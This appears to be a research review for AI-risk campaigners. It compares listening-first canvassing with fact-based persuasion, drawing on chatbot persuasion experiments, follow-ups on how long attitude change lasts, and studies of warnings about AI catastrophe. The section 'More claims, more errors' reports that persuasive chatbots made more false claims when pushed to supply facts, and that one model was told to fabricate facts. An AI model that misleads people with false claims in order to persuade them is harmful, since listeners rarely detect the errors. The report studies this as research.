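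If good listening makes people less extreme, it may pose a risk for campaigners. A volunteer who only listens might make a dismissive person take AI risk a little more seriously, but might also make a very worried person take it a little less seriously. No experiment described here tested this.

Who does the talking may also matter. In the laboratory, the participant does most of it and the listener has no message to deliver, whereas a canvasser who tells a story takes up some of the time and reveals what she wants. DeMarree and colleagues note that people may see her attentive behaviour as a sales technique and feel threatened by it. They also ask whether high-quality listening is possible when the listener wants to persuade, since such listening involves accepting the speaker unconditionally. This concern applies to the volunteer with a petition, but it does little to explain the immigration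 result, because participants in that study thought better of the canvassers who listened well.

Political opinions may be harder to move. In *Harmony in Political Discourse*, Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) found that listening in political conversations made speakers more open to people on the other side but did not change their political attitudes. Itzchakov is a leading researcher on the benefits of listening, and his team's result agrees with the canvassing experiment. Listening may change how people hold a political opinion, and how they feel about those who disagree, without changing which side they take.

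Some laboratory effects may also partly reflect the harm of bad listening, because researchers compare good listeners with distracted ones, who can make a speaker feel rejected. The benefits of good listening also vary between studies. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, people talked about their strengths of character, and training their partners to listen well did not make the speakers less anxious. Partners in both groups were already listening well, perhaps because the topic was pleasant, so the training had little to add.

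### Listening to learn what to say

A canvasser can also listen in order to choose a better message. When the nurse mentioned her hospital's triage program, the volunteer learned that unexplained decisions bothered her and could talk about those instead of economic forecasts. DeMarree and colleagues describe canvassers who asked about people's values and then appealed to those values, which made them more persuasive.

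The experiment by Santoro and colleagues does not rule out this benefit, because it tested whether being listened to made people more receptive to a story. Kalla, Broockman and their co-author Roni Porat have since planned experiments on "persuasion-oriented listening", in which canvassers adapt their appeal to a person's concerns. The Russell Sage Foundation has given them a grant for this work. If the method works, a volunteer at a street stall should ask questions early and use the answers to decide what to say next, but he would still need to make an appeal.

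Asking questions may have a separate benefit. DeMarree and colleagues report that people see a speaker who asks them to elaborate on their views as more open-minded, and become more open to the speaker's message in return. But research on this has generally measured how receptive people feel, not whether they change their minds, and the immigration experiment shows why the difference matters.

### Stories about something that has not happened

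If personal stories account for most of canvassing's effect, a campaign about AI catastrophe has a problem, because nobody has lived through a loss of human control. Canvassers on other issues can describe a real neighbour who has already suffered from the policy they want to change. Kalla and Broockman left open whether their method would work on subjects such as climate change, where personal stories are harder to tell and to draw out. They also mention a canvassing experiment on abortion in which stories failed to persuade.

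Personal experiences may earn more respect from political opponents than facts do, even though more people expect facts to. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. About 56% said facts and 21% said personal experience. In another study in the paper, 153 people in North Carolina discussed guns face to face with someone who took the opposite side. They showed more respect to opponents who described personal experiences than to those who cited facts.

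Three further studies asked people to rate imagined opponents in the gun debate, and varied one feature of the experience at a time:

- **Relevance.** An experience with guns earned an average respect rating of 5.19, compared with 4.40 for facts. An unrelated misfortune, the loss of a business, earned 4.29, no better than facts.
- **Harm.** A story that involved harm or danger, such as using a gun to protect one's family from an intruder, earned 5.34. A relevant but harmless experience, such as taking a safety course, earned 4.55, and facts earned 3.95.
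- **Closeness.** Respect averaged 5.08 for people who had suffered themselves, 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had suffered, and 4.21 for those who had only read about someone who had.

Kubin and colleagues measured respect, not persuasion, and a listener can respect a speaker without being persuaded. Still, a future AI catastrophe fits the last two features poorly. Nobody has suffered one, so a canvasser can't even cite a stranger's story from a newspaper.

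A campaigner could substitute, for example, a story about harm that AI has already done. A man whose insurer's software refused his claim, and who never found anyone able to explain why, has a real and personal grievance. His story might well persuade the nurse that AI companies need independent safety standards. It is less relevant to extinction, and a listener may see it as an argument for better insurance software. If the volunteer presents it as evidence that AI could kill everyone, he also claims more than the story supports.

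Another substitute is the experience of someone who works on AI. An engineer could describe the week she decided to leave a well-paid job because she no longer believed her company could control what it was building. Her story would be relevant and first-hand, and it would involve a personal sacrifice, but she would not have experienced the harm she fears. The listener would learn that an informed person is frightened, which is some evidence about the danger, but would still have to decide whether she was right.

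Most volunteers have never worked at an AI company, but they can talk about how they changed their own minds. A volunteer might say, "I thought this was science fiction until my brother, who programs for a living, told me he'd stopped being able to check the code." That experience is relevant, though not very dramatic, and the safety-course result suggests that even an experience in which no one was harmed may earn more respect than a statistic.

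The volunteer could also ask for the listener's story. The canvassers in the immigration experiment asked voters about compassion, which voters and immigrants had both experienced in some form, rather than about immigration law, which most voters would not have dealt with. A similar question about AI might be, "Have you ever depended on something you couldn't control or switch off?" The nurse might remember a ventilator alarm that nobody could silence, or a computer system that locked the ward out of its records.

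An AI campaign would have to test its questions to find one that works. The immigration groups spent about six weeks trying out prompts on voters who were not in the study. They rejected one about a time when voters had shown compassion to someone else, because it did less to help voters understand what immigrants go through. An AI campaign would also be trying to change a different kind of attitude. The canvassing stories made people think more kindly of a group and support policies that would help its members. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control may already sympathize with everyone it would kill. She needs a reason to think AI could escape, and a moving story about one person may not give her one.

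## What AI-run conversations show about asking versus informing

Asking and informing are hard to compare when people hold the conversations, because canvassers differ in manner and take time to train. Even the experiment by Santoro and colleagues had only about 371 people in each group. With a chatbot, researchers can write several sets of instructions, called prompts, and randomly assign one to each of thousands of conversations. They might instruct the model to listen first in some conversations and lead with facts in others, while keeping the model and the mix of people and issues the same. They can also count what the model said.

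These experiments concern subjects such as tax, immigration and nuclear disarmament, so what they imply for warnings about AI catastrophe is an inference.

### Eight ways to instruct a chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with a combined sample of 76,977 in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

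A basic prompt instructing the AI only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.34 points relative to the control group. A prompt instructing it to supply facts and evidence raised agreement by 10.60 points. The table compares all eight prompts with the basic one. The last two columns cover only the final experiment, which used the newest models.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments | Difference, final experiment | Checkable claims per conversation, final experiment |
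|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Combined | Switch between all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a personal story | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
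| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen, then give evidence | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The deep canvassing prompt did worst. Its overall shortfall of 1.53 points (margin of error 1.1 to 2.0) is too large to be due to chance. It fell short in all four rounds of conversations, though in two the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

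People who talked to a model with the listening-first prompt still moved about 6.8 points towards its position. That was roughly two-thirds as far as people moved when the model had the information prompt and argued from the start.

### Why listening first cost something

The deep canvassing prompt instructed the model to open with questions, reflect the answers back with phrases such as "What I hear you saying is", and offer evidence only after it understood the person's main view. Conversations averaged seven turns, and participants could leave after two, so questions took up time the model could have used to present evidence.

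Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between prompts to the number of factual claims. On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, but that rate fits some of the results badly. In the final experiment, the deep canvassing prompt produced about two fewer claims than the basic prompt, so it should have been 0.6 points less persuasive, but the gap was 3.5 points. The social norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and persuaded people less. What a claim is about probably matters too. For example, a statistic about how many neighbours support a rail line can be checked, but it is little evidence of whether the line is worth building.

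The prompts also changed the model's tone and the order of the conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.99.

The prompt also did not reproduce deep canvassing as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers practised it. They exchanged personal stories with voters, whereas this prompt included anecdotes only as one kind of evidence. The separate storytelling prompt required a story, but one presented as coming from someone the model had recently spoken to online. The model presumably had to invent that person, and an invented stranger may be less moving than a canvasser's real neighbour. The result is therefore stronger evidence against listening first than against true stories.

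### Other chatbots that ask questions

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive conversations, on controversial issues in the United States. All were about equally persuasive. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that one of the methods was motivational interviewing (MI), and that it was often the least effective. With differences this small, its low ranking may be due to chance. Still, the study tests MI's effect on political opinions more directly than any trial on drinking or vaccines does, and it found no sign of an advantage.

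In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For the later GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. But a nine-minute conversation can hold much more than 200 words, so the benefit may come from the extra material rather than the exchange.

An AI can use deep canvassing to change minds. In the preprint *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 American adults talked to a chatbot about either immigration or a neutral topic. Immediately afterward, those who had discussed immigration showed less prejudice (d = 0.13) and more support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.15) than the control group, but both effects had shrunk by more than half five weeks later. Because the control topic was neutral, the comparison shows only that the method works better than no persuasion. This is consistent with the result for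 the deep canvassing prompt, which also changed opinions, but less than the alternatives did.

Asking can also help a speaker choose which facts to present. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had participants describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then responded to that evidence, and belief in the theory fell. Unlike an MI counsellor, the chatbot used the answer to choose what to rebut. If a nurse says AI is mostly hype, a volunteer using this method would ask why she thinks so and respond to her reasons.

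The 2025 study suggests that such tailoring adds little on ordinary policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and sometimes their age, education and politics. This information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. Models without it could still learn about the person during the conversation, so the figure understates what a persuader gains from knowing the listener. Tailoring may also help more with conspiracy theories, because believers rely on specific pieces of evidence that a general argument would miss.

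Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one of the two people in a divisive online conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy they discussed. Itzchakov's team found the same pattern when people discussing politics listened well to each other.

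### Changing opinions and collecting signatures

Most of these experiments measured only what people thought, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they did. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails and submitting the form. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

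The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to improve their opinion of the petition and the worst way to get them to sign it:

| Strategy | Increase in the share who signed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
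| Combined: choose freely among all the techniques | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Give information about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the top and bottom rows. They included appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing.

In general, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, the second figure is consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The evidence about learning supports the same conclusion, though. Versions with higher self-reported learning changed opinions more (r = 0.87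 in the first experiment) but did not collect more signatures (r = −0.15).

One reason may be that the changes in opinion and the additional signatures came from different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. Someone who moves from firm to mild opposition has changed her mind considerably but still won't sign. A supporter may need only a link and a reason to click on it now.

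The same division could apply to AI risk. Someone who doubts the danger may need facts, while someone who has meant for months to write to their legislator may need help choosing a day to do it. Most Americans already support independent safety standards, so many people who pass a stall may be in the second group.

None of the eight strategies consisted of listening, so these experiments can't show whether drawing out a supporter's own reasons would have collected more signatures. The planning strategy comes closest to MI, but the chatbot started with a particular action already chosen.

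### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down machine

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots that used the information strategy with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told participants whether they were typing to a person or a chatbot.

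The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points compared with a control group. The AI raised it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, and it also outperformed the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In a further test, they limited the AI to short messages and delayed its replies to match the debaters' pace.

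| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

When slowed to human speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The slowdown cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by 7. Across 13 groups of people and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

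This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write, but weaker evidence that it depended on the number of claims, because a 55-word message also has less room for explanation and answering objections. The coached debaters seem to have made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

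Many opponents changed their minds after the AI gave them a large number of facts, though this might be expected to provoke resistance. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of people.

In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to questions when someone seemed hard to convince.

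In a final study, an AI and 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Information may therefore encourage action when it is about the action itself, although the researchers tested no other AI strategy for comparison. The accountant who thought writing to her representative was pointless might respond better to evidence about what letters accomplish than to another argument about extinction.

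### More claims, more errors

Models that persuaded people by supplying more information often got more of it wrong. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate. In the final experiment, accuracy fell for every model under the information prompt:

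| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3, made by xAI | 73% | 45% |

In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues included some newer models in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, and found that some models were more accurate than the people and others were far less accurate.

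The errors don't seem to have made the models persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up facts whenever that would help. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The errors may occur because a model told to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

Listeners were poor at detecting these mistakes. In the comparison with human experts, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones. A volunteer who tries to get through twenty facts about AI will probably get some wrong, and he can't count on the nurse to notice. She may discover the errors later, when he isn't there to correct them.

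### From a paid chat to a street stall

Participants in these studies were paid. In the comparison with human experts, they typically stayed for 14 minutes, while a passer-by at a stall can leave after one sentence. A friendly question might keep her there long enough to hear the facts, which would be an advantage of the elicitive style. The experiments could hardly detect this advantage, because the payment already gave participants a reason to stay.

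A person speaking can't match the AI's pace either. At an ordinary speaking rate, each of its 294-word messages would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would stand and listen to several of them. But typing also slowed the debaters, who took 95 seconds to produce 54 words that a person could say in about 20 seconds. A volunteer can therefore convey more in conversation than the debaters could in text, though far less than the AI.

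A machine also can't offer a human relationship, and people may care less about being heard by something that has no stake in their lives. In the fundraising study, however, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. They didn't know which they were talking to, and they might have felt differently if they had known. The human persuaders were strangers too, so the results are weak evidence about conversations between friends.

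Information can work even without much trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with a chatbot about an economic misconception they held. Warning people that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%, so most of it remained.

A chatbot might also be bad at listening. If it repeats "What I hear you saying is" every other turn, it may sound scripted, and results from the deep canvassing prompt would then understate how useful listening is. But skilled human listening did not detectably increase persuasion in the experiment by Santoro and colleagues either, so the chatbot's poor listening is less likely to be the whole explanation.

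The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of a main estimate for catastrophic AI risk. The 2025 study included AI regulation and ethics among its issues, but its main estimates combine all 707 positions. One result suggests that information could matter more on this subject than on most. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), and few people know much about how an AI system might escape human control.

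However, someone arguing about tax or railways can draw on plenty of statistics. A volunteer can tell the nurse what researchers have said about the danger of AI, or what an AI system did in a test, but he can't look up whether a future system will escape control, because that is a forecast.

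## How long changed attitudes last

Most of the chatbot experiments measured opinion minutes after the conversation ended. A campaign needs longer-lasting changes, because a nurse who talks to a volunteer in March may not vote until November. Retention is the share of a message's immediate effect that researchers can still measure at a later date:

retention = later gap between message group and control group ÷ immediate gap between them

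If people who hear a warning are 10 points more worried than the control group that day and 4 points more worried a month later, retention is 40%.

### Two ways for an effect to fade

An effect may decay exponentially, losing the same share of what remains in each period. If 40% remains after 30 days, then 40% of that, or 16%, remains after 60 days, and about 1% remains after 150. The half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half, is then 30 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 23 days.

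An effect may also drop quickly and then level off. Suppose 35% of the initial effect is permanent and the other 65% decays exponentially, falling to 5% of the initial effect by day 30. The total on day 30 is again 40%.

| Days since the message | Exponential decay | Decay that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 60 | 16% | 35% |
| 150 | 1% | 35% |

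Both curves perfectly fit the results of a study whose only follow-up is on day 30. But after five months, one curve predicts that almost none of the attitude change remains, while the other predicts that more than a third does. Researchers need at least one more follow-up to tell the curves apart.

Retention can also mislead because it describes groups, not individuals, as Coppock (2017) points out in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*. If half the audience changed their minds at once and then changed back, while the other half came round later, retention would be 100% even though none of the initial changes lasted. Retention is also erratic when the immediate effect is small, because it is calculated by dividing by that effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, a chatbot's effect on moral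 judgments was slightly larger after two weeks than at first, possibly by chance.

Chance differences between groups can also make an effect seem to last. If more of the already worried people happen to be assigned to the message group, they raise its average both immediately and a month later. *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (2026) shows that the usual way of pooling studies doesn't account for this error shared by both measurements, and so tends to overestimate how much of the effect remains.

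### What the follow-ups found

Two recent chatbot experiments add to the follow-ups from canvassing, counselling and AI persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy.

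| What people received | Source | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing on transgender people | Broockman and Kalla, 2016 | 3 months | Effect still present |
| Deep canvassing on immigration | Kalla and Broockman, 2020 | 3–6 months | About 70% of the effect at one week |
| A canvasser's story about an immigrant | Santoro and colleagues | 5 weeks | Effect still present |
| Deep canvassing by AI | *Deep canvassing using AI* | 5 weeks | 30–40% |
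| Political conversation with GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political conversation with newer AI models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Political conversation with a human persuader | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 5%, not clearly above zero |
| AI rebuttal of a conspiracy theory | Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2 months | No detectable loss |
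| AI conversation favourable to social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% |
| AI conversation about Republicans | *Synthetic Contact with AI* | 1 week | Less than half |
| MI before a treatment programme | Trials described by Miller and Rose | 3–6 months | Clients twice as likely to be abstinent |
| MI for risky drinking | Trial in Córdoba | 12 months | A 16-point larger drop than with ordinary advice |

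Canvassing on immigration and chatbot conversations were measured from different baselines, so the 70% figure for canvassing doesn't by itself show that its effects are far more durable. The chatbot experiments measured opinion as soon as the conversation ended. The canvassing surveys began four days after the visit, so they would have missed any steep early drop. Canvassing's effect on policy views was d = 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The apparent rise from 0.06 to 0.08 is well within the margin of error.

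There is no figure for how much of the initial effect of motivational interviewing (MI) lasts, because nobody can measure a change in someone's drinking at the moment a session ends. MI's results also concern a habit that brings its own rewards, unlike worrying about AI.

The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that decay slows down. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and decay is exponential, only about 0.01% should remain after ten months. In the 2026 study, which typically followed up ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). About 15% of the effect remained, which is far more than exponential decay predicts but far less than 35%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

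The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. The margin of error on the later figure runs from −1.1 to 1.9, so the share of their effect that lasted may have been as large as the AI's. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on charitable giving about four and a half months later, when Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 bonus.

None of these follow-ups tested a warning about catastrophic AI risk. AI Impacts did test such arguments, but its participants gave their second estimate in the same survey. Any estimate of how long the effect of an AI warning lasts is therefore a guess based on studies of other topics.

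### Which messages last

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tracked more closely how changed opinions fade. They randomly assigned online participants to read nothing or one of five published opinion articles, each taking a libertarian position such as support for a flat tax. Most readers spent two to four minutes on their article. Participants answered questions about the policies immediately, then again after 10 and 30 days. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects the number of participants to 3,571 and the average immediate effect to 0.52 standard deviations, which is large for a single article.

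About 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30. Exponential decay would have left only 14% (0.52³) after 30 days. Coppock calls this pattern a "hockey stick". He suggests that people give a new argument too much weight at first, then keep it in mind but give it a steadier, lower weight.

About a third of the participants had dropped out by day 30, but the dropout rate was similar whichever article they had read. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid for the survey. Two of the researchers worked there, and its scholars wrote four of the articles. Coppock and colleagues also ran the experiment on 2,181 journalists, legislative staff and other professionals. The articles changed their opinions about half as much as those of the other participants, and roughly half of that smaller change remained after 10 days.

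Some messages have shorter-lived effects. *Why depolarization is hard* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the summary of a study that pooled 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American partisans. The average attempt reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks.

How long an attitude change lasts may depend partly on whether the message gives people new information or only brings existing thoughts to mind. Coppock, who had predicted that the effects of new information would last longer, followed up 18 experiments after about 10 days and found that 44% of the average effect remained. Retention was 58% for the messages he expected to last and 18% for those he expected to fade. Evidence about whether executions deter crime kept 93% of its effect. Describing gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a strong effect at first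 and none later. The size of the immediate effect did not predict how much of it would last.

In one of these experiments, participants who learned what most economists thought about several policies moved towards the economists' view, but only 15% of that movement remained 10 days later. Coppock suspects they had simply given the answer they had just learned was correct. If warnings about AI work the same way, the common message that "many AI researchers are worried" may lose its effect faster than an explanation of how a system could escape human control.

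### Whether people's own reasons last longer

Advocates of elicitive outreach often expect its effects to last longer, even if it changes fewer minds immediately. Psychologists give two reasons why they might. The first is self-persuasion. People have little motive to argue against reasons they came up with themselves. The second is elaboration, or careful thought about an issue. People who have thought an issue through connect their opinion to other things they know, which should make the opinion easier to remember and defend.

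A 1967 experiment by the psychologist William Watts supports the idea that opinion changes last longer when people produce the arguments themselves. Some students wrote an argument for a position and others read one. Their opinions changed by similar amounts at first, but six weeks later the writers had kept more of the change. Watts told the writers which side to argue for, whereas a nurse answering open questions about AI can come up with reasons to dismiss the danger. If self-generated reasons last longer, those will too.

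*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared asking people for their own reasons with giving them reasons. The experiment randomly assigned 554 British adults to different chatbots. An interviewing chatbot asked people about their values and reflected their answers back without adding facts. A debunking chatbot asked about their concerns and answered with evidence. Both held six rounds of conversation. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

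| Two weeks later, compared with the control group | Interview | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to support refugees | +1.0 points | +2.2 points |
| Support for refugee policies | +4.2 points | +4.3 points |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero, and the margins of error for the policy results run from about −5 to 13. Neither chatbot had a clear immediate effect, so we can't meaningfully compare how long their effects lasted. There is no sign that elicited reasons last longer, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage. A third chatbot, which had people imagine being refugees, looked more promising, with a gain of 9.6 points in policy support after two weeks. Bashardoust and colleagues estimate that they would need about 200 people per group, roughly twice as many as they had, to detect even that effect reliably.

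*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Among 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The estimated effect was just as large two weeks later, though the margin of error runs from about half to one and a half times the original effect. The study's comparison also does not show that the effect of giving people reasons would have faded faster. Becoming more willing to doubt oneself is also different from adopting a particular view about AI.

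Deep canvassers end a conversation by asking whether the voter's mind has changed, and this question might also help a change last. But Kalla and Broockman did not compare conversations with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

Other results count against the elaboration account. If the AI's long, fast messages in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues discouraged careful thought, their effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, but it did not. In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, good listening prompted extra thought, but this did not make the story more persuasive. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a personalised AI dialogue at first corrected more misconceptions than a textbook passage, but most of that advantage had gone after two months. The loss might reflect shallow learning or ordinary decay.

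### Opposing messages

A person who changes their mind may change it back after hearing a counterargument. The nurse may leave the stall worried, then read the next morning that talk of extinction is a marketing trick. In AI Impacts' survey, far more people lowered their estimates of the danger in the round that included counterarguments, which suggests that such replies matter.

Inoculation tries to prepare people for opposing arguments by raising a weak form of an objection and answering it before an opponent can use it. A volunteer might say, "You'll hear that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Some may, but plenty of academics who sell nothing are worried too." In the early 1960s, the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the technique on beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. When these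 beliefs were later attacked, people who had read objections and answers to them held on to their beliefs better than people who had read only supporting arguments.

Those people had probably never heard anyone argue against toothbrushing. Many Americans have already heard that AI risk is hype, so a volunteer is often responding to an objection rather than addressing it before they hear it. Answering one false claim also may not help people judge the next one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people used an AI to help them judge whether information was true. Over four weeks, they became less accurate at judging new items without it.

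### Repetition

Campaigns can also repeat a message before its effect wears off. Suppose a monthly conversation raises worry by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If decay is exponential and every conversation works as well as the first, worry eventually rises to about 17 points above its starting level after each conversation (10 ÷ (1 − 0.4)) and falls to about 7 points above it before the next. The second assumption is optimistic, because someone who has already heard the case four times may learn little from hearing it again.

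Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip could last up to a week. But they concluded that measuring how the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that getting the message to people at all is also difficult. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot the researchers had built. With some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The subject seldom fitted, and even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of those people never saw a mention of the policy. Opinions in the group moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among people who had been using an ordinary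 chatbot and then had a single open conversation about basic income. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect. The experiment tested rare, disguised arguments, so repeated open conversations might still add up.

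## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Several studies have measured the immediate effects of warnings about AI catastrophe, but nobody has measured how long those effects last. Few of the studies had a randomly assigned control group. None compared a speaker who listens with one who argues, so they show how people respond to persuasive outreach but not to listening-first methods.

### What people do with a warning

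*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested critics' frequent complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. The study involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants, chosen at random, read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

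The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risk and no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risk, whichever headlines they had read. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The critics may also be worried about institutions, and this experiment's results don't address that concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, points out that extinction risk could still take up regulators' attention or research money even if ordinary readers can worry about two things at once.

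Longer texts also change people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets and asked for their views of AI before and after. The questions covered whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Four packets were neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

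The Doomsday packet changed people's views substantially. Hou and colleagues included it only to check that a single reading session could change views at all, so just 97 of the 815 participants in their analysis read it. The packet also covered several dangers, so the change can't be attributed to the extinction risk in particular.

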